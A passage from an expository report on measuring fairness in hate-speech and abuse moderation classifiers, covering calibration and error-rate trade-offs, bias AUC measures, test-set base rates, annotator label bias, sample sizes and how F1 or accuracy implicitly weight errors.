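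Calibration guarantees little to the people who write posts or the people those posts target. Some writers require only that equal scores carry equal risk in each group, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that a score that is highest for the safest people would meet this requirement. Calibration also doesn't guarantee equal precision. Suppose a system removes 100 posts from each of two groups, all with calibrated scores of either 0.9 or 0.6. If 80 posts from the first group score 0.9 but only 20 from the second do, precision is 84% for the first group and 66% for the second.

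### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the earlier formula for precision to give the false positive rate. With p for the base rate,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

If B matched A's precision of 62% at the same recall, only the first factor would differ between them. That factor is about a quarter as large in B, so B's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.25%. An acceptable post would then be about four times as likely to be removed in A as in B.

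The platform could not equalize precision instead while keeping both false positive rates at 1%, because B's recall would have to be 325%. Even if the classifier caught all 500 abusive posts in B, its precision there would be only 33%.

The same arithmetic lay behind a public dispute about the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score had marked 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score's precision was about the same for both groups. Both claims were correct. ProPublica's error rates, combined with rearrest rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, imply precision of about 63% and 59% respectively.

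Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Acceptable posts have the same average score in each group.
- Abusive posts have the same average score in each group.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let x be the average score of acceptable posts and y the average score of abusive ones. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

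p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

Unless y is 1, this means x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The right-hand side is 0.0204 for A and 0.0050 for B, so x and y can't both be the same in the two communities.

Both conflicts disappear if the groups have equal base rates or if the classifier is perfect, meaning x is 0 and y is 1. Chouldechova's conflict also disappears at a threshold so strict that the system removes no acceptable posts, since precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the criteria but don't ensure it, because a classifier can still be less accurate on one group's language.

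Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. When base rates are close, the conflict is small. For example, if two groups have base rates of 2% and 1.8% and the first has a false positive rate of 1%, equal precision and recall would require a rate of about 0.9% in the second, a difference few people would object to.

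How serious the conflict is depends on whether all the criteria deserve to be met. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on this. Long thinks equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness and so sees no dilemma, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* takes a similar view. For moderation, this view seems to dismiss the conflict too quickly, since authors and targets have separate complaints, and a platform that resolves one may still have to address the other.

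### Measures made for text

All of these criteria require sorting posts into groups. Platforms often don't know their users' race or sexuality, so most text research sorts posts by the group they mention. This is an imperfect substitute for sorting by the author's group or by the group the post targets, because a post containing "gay" may come from a gay author, an attacker or a journalist.

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, tried to study authors directly. They used software to estimate age, race and gender from profile photos, and it agreed with human annotators on 83%, 88% and 94% of a small sample, respectively. They avoided guessing race from the tweets themselves, because the words used to assign the groups might then also cause any difference in the classifier's errors. This precaution mattered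 because, in their English data, some words that earlier work had associated with Black authors were more typical of white authors.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with mentions. Their classifier had learned from 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and it gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". To measure the problem, they put about 50 identity terms into the same templates, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless, and added up the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate:

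False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over the terms t.

The false negative version is calculated the same way. When the team added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to the training data, the false positive figure fell from 74.1 to 52.9 and the false negative figure from 36.7 to 30.7. A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so these totals probably add up results from the ten copies of each model the team trained. If so, the average gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

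The sum is convenient for tracking progress on a fixed list of terms, but it doesn't show which groups the classifier performs poorly on. A term with an unusually low false positive rate adds as much as one with an unusually high rate, and longer lists give bigger totals. Computing the sum also requires a threshold.

Dixon and colleagues used AUROC, often shortened to AUC, to avoid choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Computing it separately for each group can miss an obvious bias. In their example, a classifier gives much higher scores to every comment containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Among comments containing the same word, it still usually ranks toxic ones above harmless ones, and AUC is 0.93 for all three words.

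Their solution, pinned AUC, computes AUC on a mixture of a group's comments and an equal number drawn from all comments. It was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two groups, so it correctly distinguished "short" from them.

*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same team, reports that the measure can obscure bias unless the test set carefully controls the share of abusive posts in each group. Suppose a classifier's only failing is that it ranks acceptable posts about one group above abusive posts from the general sample half the time. If half the posts in each part of the mixture are abusive, pinned AUC is 0.875. If that share rises to 80% for the group, pinned AUC rises to 0.945, even though the classifier is the same, because the test set contains fewer of the acceptable posts that it gets wrong.

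Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three measures. Each compares one set of abusive posts with one set of acceptable posts, so the proportion of abusive posts no longer affects the score. "Background" means all posts outside the group.

| Measure | Abusive posts from | Acceptable posts from | What a low value signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Poor separation within the group, so errors of both kinds |
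| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Wrongful removals in the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Missed abuse in the group |

Four posts are enough to show the difference.

| Post | Mentions gay people | Abusive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate all gay people" | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| "I am a gay man" | Yes | No | 0.7 |
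| "Shut up, you idiot" | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| "Lovely weather today" | No | No | 0.1 |

Each of these AUCs is the share of pairs, made up of one abusive and one harmless post, in which the classifier scores the abusive post higher. Here each measure has only one pair, so its value is 1 or 0. Subgroup AUC compares the two posts that mention gay people and is 1. BNSP AUC compares "I hate all gay people" with the post about the weather and is also 1. BPSN AUC compares the insult with "I am a gay man" and is 0 because the harmless post scores higher, so no single threshold can remove the insult and keep the harmless post. If both posts about gay people scored 0.65 lower, at 0.25 and 0.05, BPSN AUC would be 1. BNSP AUC would still be 1, but only because the weather post scores below 0.25. If the weather post scored 0.3, BNSP AUC would be 0, and any threshold low enough to remove the hateful post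 would also remove the weather post.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Google's Perspective API. On template sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated hateful sentences about gay people from harmless ones, but more often than not it ranked the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. In a later version, trained with Dixon and colleagues' method, BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was clear in short ones, which the extra training data had targeted, but much smaller across comments of all lengths.

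### What ranking measures leave out

A classifier can rank posts well and still perform badly at the threshold a platform uses to remove them. Suppose harmless posts about one group score 0.45, other harmless posts score 0.1, and all abusive posts score above 0.8. All three AUCs are 1. A threshold of 0.8 causes no errors, but a threshold of 0.4 removes every harmless post about the group and no other harmless posts.

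Perspective API's later version had a milder form of this problem. BPSN AUC for "black" was 1.0 after rounding, but Borkan and colleagues also calculated how often harmless sentences about one group scored higher than harmless sentences about the rest. Their figure implies that sentences with "black" did so 82% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed classifier. Whether this harms anyone depends on the threshold, and Borkan and colleagues warn that their measures don't guarantee the same results at every threshold.

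Ranking measures such as AUROC can also hide very low recall. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one set-up of the Laya model had a precision of 72.3% on a hate-speech test set but a recall of 6.1%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show that the classifier missed 94% of the hateful posts. Comparing recall between groups might not show this either, because a classifier that misses nearly everything will have similarly low recall for every group. *Lost in Moderation* avoids the problem by reporting AUROC alongside the error rates for each target group.

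The effect of a biased score also depends on what the platform does with it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a site whose classifier scores comments containing "gay" too highly. If the site removes high-scoring comments, it becomes harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later. If the site publishes comments in batches, the bias may not affect commenters.

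### How the threshold changes the comparison

Moving the threshold can change the gap between groups, and one measure of the gap can grow while another shrinks. For example, if raising the threshold cuts one group's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and another's from 0.5% to 0.02%, the difference falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.08, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. A platform could cite the difference to claim that it had nearly closed the gap, while a critic could cite the ratio to claim that the gap had more than doubled. Reporting each group's rate lets readers check either claim.

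COMPAS had about equal precision for Black and white defendants only when the cut-off for high risk was 4 or more, but its error rates differed between the two groups across the whole range of cut-offs.

There is less evidence from text. Achara and Chhabra compared moderation tools at a threshold of 0.5, then at 0.7, and found that the change could make a tool more or less fair. Using one threshold for every tool is also a problem because the same number can mean different things from one tool to another. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that the threshold giving the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, varied substantially between hate-speech detectors. Some detectors did almost equally well over a wide range of thresholds, while others got sharply worse outside a narrow range.

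Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested the problem most directly, but on face recognition. As the threshold rose, the gap in accuracy between groups fell from about 17 percentage points to 7, while the gap in false negative rates stayed low and fairly stable. Alsayed formed the groups from the first letters of people's names, so this is weak evidence about discrimination. It may be more useful as a warning that sizeable gaps can appear between groups with no important differences.

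### Choosing by type of harm

Ruf and Detyniecki suggest, as a rule of thumb, focusing on precision when a positive prediction leads to punishment and on recall when it leads to help. Content moderation does both, since removing a post punishes its author and helps its target. For authors, the false positive rate is usually a better choice than precision, because precision depends on how many other people in the group break the rules.

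| Harm | Sort posts by | Compare | Check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors lose acceptable posts | Author group | False positive rate | Whether one group has more borderline posts, and whether raters are misreading them |
| Harmless discussion of a group disappears | Group mentioned | False positive rate, with BPSN AUC before a threshold exists | Real posts as well as templates |
| Targets face abuse that stays up | Target group | Recall, with BNSP AUC before a threshold exists | The number and severity of missed posts |
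| Authors get strikes because of removals | Author group | Precision | Differences in base rates |
| Moderators rely on misleading scores | Author group and target group | Calibration | Whether scores separate abusive posts from acceptable ones |
| Any of these, but no reliable labels exist | Author group | Removal rate | Samples of the removed posts, since a gap alone doesn't show who is wronged |

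A platform that removes posts at one threshold and sends them to moderators at another needs the error rates at both.

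## Test data and labels that make group figures trustworthy

To calculate these error rates, a platform needs a test set, which is a sample of posts that people have read and labelled as abusive or acceptable. Many test sets contain a far higher share of abuse than any platform does, and some have labels that repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### Test sets with too much abuse

Abuse is rare, so researchers who label random posts spend most of their time on harmless ones. Many search for likely abuse instead. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used collection of 24,783 tweets that began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. Annotators judged only 17% of them to be neither hateful nor offensive.

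Other researchers balance their data on purpose. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, used equal numbers of hateful and other posts where it had enough data, about 10,000 posts per language. This stops English or German from looking easier just because more data exists. Balancing is a sensible way to compare languages, but precision falls as abuse becomes rarer, so precision on a test set where half the posts are abusive is a poor guide to precision in use.

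The table converts precision on a balanced test set to precision at three realistic base rates, assuming recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| Precision on a half-abusive test set | Base rate 1.7% | Base rate 0.7% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 95% | 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 99% | 63% | 41% | 17% |

Recall and the false positive rate carry over to a real platform only if the posts in the test set resemble the platform's own. The test set also has to be large enough to measure a very low false positive rate. If 0.7% of posts should be removed and recall is 80%, the classifier can wrongly remove only about 6 in every 10,000 acceptable posts for 90% of its removals to be correct. A test set with 1,000 acceptable posts would usually show one such error or none, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

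### One day of Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by sampling at random. They took all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, dropped the retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive (insults and swearing that didn't attack a group) or neutral.

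On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

The team then tested publicly available classifiers using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Their mean score was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences. The best classifier never had a threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%.

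Some of this drop comes from the difference in base rates. A classifier that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which is 0.7% on HateDay. The base rate in HateCheck is much higher. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), 421 of its sentence templates appear in identical form for all seven groups it covers, and 325 of those are hateful, so random ranking would score about 77% on them. Relative to chance, 9.4% is therefore a bigger improvement than 87.2%, but the low score still matters to a platform, which has to work with the real base rate.

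The rest of the drop comes from the kind of posts people write. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive. Up to 66% of the hate in German targeted political groups, which academic datasets rarely cover. Across the twelve samples, classifiers did better where the targets in academic datasets matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve samples are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that a platform gains more from labelling its own posts than from adding another public dataset.

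These classifiers are old and small. Most of the specialised ones had about 110 million parameters, and the two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, had 8 billion each. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on a larger sample from the same day. GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. The test used a single prompt with no further training, and stronger models have come out since, so this result may understate what is possible now.

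The two studies also show that a classifier's measured performance depends heavily on the rule annotators apply. The later study followed Twitter's policy, which did not list political groups as protected. Perspective API's average precision on German tweets was 12% in the later study, down from 19% in HateDay, while on Portuguese tweets it rose from about 15% to 21%. The later samples were larger, which may explain some of the change. Still, a platform that tests a classifier against someone else's definition of hate may get figures that are wrong for its own rule, by different amounts for different groups.

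### Labels that repeat the classifier's mistakes

Labelling errors distort metrics more when abuse is rare. Suppose 140 of 20,000 posts are abusive, and annotators wrongly mark 0.5% of the acceptable ones as abusive. That adds 99 false labels to the 140 true ones, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 59%.

HateDay's annotators all agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are easy to label, so this figure doesn't show how well they agreed on hateful ones. In part of the later study, at least one of three annotators marked 423 tweets as hateful, and all three did so for only 103 of them. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of abuse or other violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any. The first author also reviewed every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful. That review could correct acceptable tweets labelled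 as hateful, but not hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

Random labelling errors generally make every classifier look worse. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make a biased classifier look good. Suppose a test set has 1,050 posts in a minority dialect, of which 50 are abusive. The annotators misread the dialect and mark 150 of the 1,000 acceptable posts as abusive too. A classifier trained on similar labels flags those 150 posts, 20 other acceptable posts and 40 of the 50 abusive posts.

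| | Using the annotators' labels | Using correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 200 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 2.4% | 17% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Precision | 90% | 19% |

If the false positive rate for standard English is 2%, an auditor using these labels would report almost no gap between the groups. Worse, an engineer who fixed the classifier so that it no longer flagged the 150 posts would see its measured recall fall from 95% to 20%, and would probably undo the fix.

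Sap and colleagues found signs of this in two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the collection of 24,783 tweets, and of 0.35 with "abusive" in the other, which had about 100,000.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier did too. The 46.3% also counts only errors measured against the annotators' labels. If annotators had marked harmless tweets as offensive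 and the classifier flagged those as well, the true rate was higher.

The problem extended beyond those collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, classifiers trained on all five sets predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard American English.

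*How AI Fails* (2025) ran a public classifier called toxic-bert on samples of 10,000 posts and found an average toxicity score of 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. These averages can't show how much of the gap is error, because the posts might also differ in content.

Better instructions may help. Sap and colleagues had new annotators judge 1,351 tweets. Those who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among those who were also told the likely dialect and asked to treat it as a clue to the author's race. This shows that context changes labels, but the new labels aren't necessarily right. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

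A platform could instead ask members of the affected group to label the posts. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares labels from members of a targeted group with labels from outsiders. Outsiders rated posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, so using outsiders' labels would tend to hide wrongful removals of posts about those groups. For posts targeting Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders overestimated harm about as often as they underestimated it, compared with members' labels.

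Members of a group also disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs, so it's worth keeping each annotator's label and a record of who gave it, not just the majority label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists several datasets that do this, including one from Google with separate pools of African American, LGBTQ and general US raters. An auditor can then calculate each error rate twice, once with members' labels and once with outsiders'. If a gap between groups appears in only one version, members and outsiders disagree about what counts as abuse, and changing the classifier's threshold won't resolve that disagreement.

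### Deciding which group a post belongs to

The size of a gap also depends on how the auditor sorts posts into groups. When Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by inferred dialect, their classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, about twice the 18.5% for white-aligned English. When they grouped a different set of tweets by the race users had reported in a survey, the average was 20.0% for African American users, about 1.5 times the 13.5% for white users.

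Comparing groups by inferred dialect and by self-reported race are both valid, but the groups differ. Many African Americans never tweet in the dialect or do so only sometimes, and some people who use it aren't African American. The correlation between inferred dialect and self-reported race was only 0.21. Sap and colleagues also kept only tweets with at least an 80% probability of belonging to a dialect, which excludes mixed cases. Self-reports are a better guide to an author's race, but few people give them. The survey covered 4,132 people, including 374 African Americans, and people who agree to share their Twitter accounts with researchers may not be typical.

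Assigning posts to the wrong group usually shrinks the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups have true false positive rates of 10% and 5%, and a fifth of the posts assigned to each group belong to the other. If the errors are random, the measured rates are 9% and 6%, so a five-point gap measures as three points. But inferring dialect from words that also trigger the classifier can exaggerate the gap, which is why Huang and colleagues worked from profile photos.

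Language is easier to detect, but it's only a rough proxy for community. Perspective API had an average precision of 10% on HateDay's English sample and 43% on its Indian sample, partly because hate was more common in the Indian tweets. Sorting by country is also limited, because HateDay relied on the locations users typed into their profiles and could place only about a quarter of users.

To compare groups that posts mention, auditors often insert identity terms into templates, as Dixon and colleagues did, so that every group gets the same test. However, 132 of the 553 HateCheck templates that mention a group don't appear for all seven groups, and 81 of those test reclaimed slurs. Including the 132 makes the test harder for some groups. The comparison is fair without them, but it omits errors on reclaimed slurs, which are among those that matter most to queer and Black users. Term lists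 also miss abuse that names nobody, such as the monkey emoji in the Brazilian football case.

HateDay's annotators wrote down whom each hateful tweet attacked, which avoids the need for a list. This works for recall, but not for false positive rates, because an acceptable post has no target.

### How many abusive posts a group needs

HateDay's Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. Suppose a classifier finds 25 of them, for a recall of 81%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, is

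[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured share, n is the number of posts it is based on and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 25/31 and n = 31, the interval runs from 64% to 91%. The classifier might miss one hateful tweet in eleven or more than one in three.

Recall can be estimated from only the 31 unacceptable tweets in the sample of 20,000. The same sample measures the false positive rate precisely, because nearly all of its tweets are acceptable. If that rate is 1%, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points. Random samples therefore give a platform much firmer figures on the harm to authors whose acceptable tweets are flagged than on the harm to targets of the abuse it misses.

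Measuring a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 abusive posts. At a base rate of 0.2%, finding them means labelling roughly 125,000 random posts. An auditor comparing groups needs about 1,100 abusive posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 80% and 75%. At the same base rate, that means labelling some 550,000 posts per group. For their later study, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets in total, which they believe is the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research.

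A cheaper method is to label a larger share of the posts that are likely to be abusive, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a platform has a million posts and removes the 10,000 with the highest scores. Its annotators label 2,000 of the removed posts and find 600 abusive. Each labelled post represents five, so an estimated 3,000 removals were correct. The annotators also label 8,000 of the other 990,000 posts and find 10 abusive. Each of these represents about 124 posts, so the platform missed an estimated 1,240 abusive posts, and its estimated recall is 71%.

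The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 10 abusive posts found in the low-scoring sample. Chance alone could easily have made that count 5 or 18, so recall could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. The method saves a lot of labelling, but missed abuse is still hard to count. The annotators also have to sample the low-scoring posts at random. If they label only posts that the classifier or users have flagged, they can't estimate recall at all.

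### Testing several gaps at once

An auditor who compares enough groups will eventually find a gap by chance. With six independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 26% chance that at least one gap will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier that uses the video, speech and on-screen text of TikTok clips to decide which are unsafe for children. They tested it on 790 clips, which they sorted into Vietnamese, English and a third group for clips whose language the software could not identify with confidence. Keeping the third group was a good decision because dropping those clips could have hidden a problem.

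| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6% to 16% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3% to 20% |
| Unknown | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |

The rate for unknown-language clips is almost twice the English rate, but chance could explain the difference. Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed, at 58 safe clips across the two groups and 6 wrongful flags, and calculates how likely each split of the flags would be if language made no difference. The 12 unknown-language clips would get exactly two flags 27% of the time. Adding the probabilities of all other splits that are no more likely gives a p-value of 0.59, so a split at least this unusual would happen more often than not.

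This doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that their test had only an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the classifier had wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe clips in the unknown group.

They had more data on an earlier stage of the system, which cuts each clip's text to 64 word pieces (the fragments into which the model splits words), because they could measure that stage on all 790 clips. They made four comparisons between Vietnamese and English clips and adjusted the p-values with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

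| Difference between Vietnamese and English clips | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces per character | 0.0003 | 4 | 0.001 |
| Share of the text that survives the cut | 0.014 | 3 | 0.042 |
| Amount of text before the cut | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Whether the system cuts the text at all | 0.21 | 1 | 0.36 |

The top two differences are significant at the 5% level. The last adjusted p-value is 0.36 rather than 0.21 because it can't be lower than the one above it. The typical Vietnamese clip keeps 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English, because the model splits Vietnamese into more pieces. A limit that looks neutral therefore makes the classifier judge Vietnamese speakers on a smaller share of what they said. Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the system with a higher limit, so they can't say whether this changes any decisions.

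The result for surviving text is also fragile. Correcting these four tests together with the six comparisons of error rates would have raised its adjusted p-value to about 0.13. An auditor should decide which tests to correct together before seeing the results, since that choice can change which results are significant.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) suggests counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a group's false positive rate is 8 points higher than everyone else's, with an interval from 3 to 13, the gap counts as 3 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 21, it counts as zero. This stops engineers from giving up accuracy to close gaps that may not exist, but it also gives a platform little reason to collect more data. A group with very few labelled posts will usually score zero, even if its true false positive rate is much higher, so the platform should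 publish the interval alongside the score.

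## What accuracy, F1, AUROC and AUPRC reward when models are selected

A team building a classifier usually trains many versions, varying the settings, the training data and when training stops. It keeps the version that scores best on a validation set, a sample of labelled posts held back from training. The choice of metric therefore determines which version users get, and most common metrics imply a relative weighting of false positives and false negatives that nobody chose.

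### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of posts that a classifier gets right. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive. A classifier that never flags anything is right about the other 9,900, so its accuracy is 99%. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% misses 20 abusive posts and wrongly flags 99 acceptable ones, so its accuracy is 98.8%. A team that selected by accuracy would therefore choose the first classifier, even though it catches no abusive posts.

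Accuracy counts every error equally, which means a cost ratio c of 1. A classifier is therefore more accurate than flagging nothing only if more than half of its flags are correct. The same classifier has a precision of 62% in community A and 29% in community B, so a team going by accuracy would run it in A and switch it off in B.

### F1 and its moving threshold

F1 leaves out the acceptable posts that the classifier correctly ignores, so a classifier can't score well by flagging nothing:

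F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Choosing the threshold that gives the highest F1, as teams usually do, changes the ratio c, even though the F1 formula gives the two errors equal weight and so also seems to imply a c of 1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the scores are calibrated, this threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

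A short argument shows why. The bottom of the fraction equals the number of flagged posts plus the number of abusive posts. Flagging one more post, with probability p of being abusive, adds 2p to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so the classifier should keep flagging posts, from the highest score down, until p falls to F1/2. Applying the rule that the threshold is 1/(1 + c) gives

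c = 2 / F1 − 1.

| Best F1 | Threshold | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 |

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it can't exceed 50%, and c, the weight of a miss relative to a wrongful removal, can't be lower than 1. Tuning for F1 is therefore wrong for any platform that considers a wrongful removal worse than a miss.

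The threshold also depends on the other posts in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a post with a 10% chance of being positive, which the classifier should flag if it has the highest score in its batch. In a large batch where every other post has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the classifier should not flag the same post.

Tuning the threshold for F1 separately in each language can produce an unfair result. Suppose the best F1 is 0.8 in English and 0.5 in Amharic. The thresholds are then half those values, 0.40 and 0.25, so a post with a 30% chance of being abusive is removed in Amharic but not in English. Amharic speakers lose posts on weaker evidence because the model is worse at their language. The lower threshold could be defended as extra protection for people attacked in Amharic, but nobody chose it for that reason. A language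 with less abuse also tends to get a lower threshold, even if the model distinguishes abusive posts equally well in it, because rarer abuse lowers precision and therefore F1.

In the extreme case, the classifier is uninformative and gives every post the base rate as its score. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging every post then maximizes expected F1, however rare positives are.

### Averages across languages or categories

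Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for several categories or languages, so it can hide a category or language where the system flags nearly everything. Lipton and colleagues found this when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853 and set thresholds to maximize macro F1. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best attainable F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so the threshold was about 0.0002. Nobody would deploy that classifier on its own, but its F1 barely affected an average over thousands of terms.

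Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories before calculating a single score. If the model has learned nothing about a rare category, it gets the best micro F1 by never flagging that category. If the model can't read a small language, for example, tuning for micro F1 would leave up all the abuse in that language, whereas tuning for macro F1 would remove every post in it.

Small samples make the outcome less predictable. With uninformative scores, flagging only the top-scoring post can by luck beat flagging everything if the sample has fewer than about (1 − b)/b² posts, where b is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.2%, this limit is about 250,000 posts, far more than most teams label in one language.

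Comparing models at a default threshold of 0.5 may also lead a team to reject a good model because its threshold is badly placed. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a test on 100,000 artificial examples in which the best classifier reached an F1 of 58.0% before threshold tuning. After tuning, two classifiers reached 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks posts by their true probability of abuse gives the best possible F1 at some threshold.

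### F-beta and recall at fixed precision

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight on misses:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP].

By the same argument as before, the best threshold is Fβ / (1 + β²). If the best F2 is 0.8, the threshold is 16% and c is 5.25. If the best F0.5 is 0.8, the threshold is 64% and c is 0.56. Choosing β gives a team some control, since c can't be lower than β², but c still rises as the model gets worse. A team that has already chosen c can avoid this by selecting the model with the lowest FP + c · FN.

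Multiplying precision by recall doesn't help either. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) examines a measure equal to half that product and finds that its best threshold is half the model's precision at that threshold, so a less precise model again gets a lower threshold.

Another option is to require a minimum precision, such as 90%, and select the model with the highest recall that meets it. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues for this approach when false alarms must be limited. It suits a platform that has promised its users that nine in ten removals will be correct. But a model can meet an overall minimum while its precision in one group falls below it. Across A and B, 2,000 of the 3,975 removals are correct, so the classifier would pass a 50% minimum even though its precision in B is 29%.

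### How AUROC and AUPRC weigh ranking mistakes

Like AUROC, AUPRC measures how well a model ranks posts, without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values found by setting the threshold at each abusive post's score in turn.

Many researchers recommend AUPRC when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that abundant negatives can dominate AUROC, so a big improvement on the rare class may hardly change it. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), researchers kept the classifier with the highest AUPRC on validation data because many abnormalities are rare.

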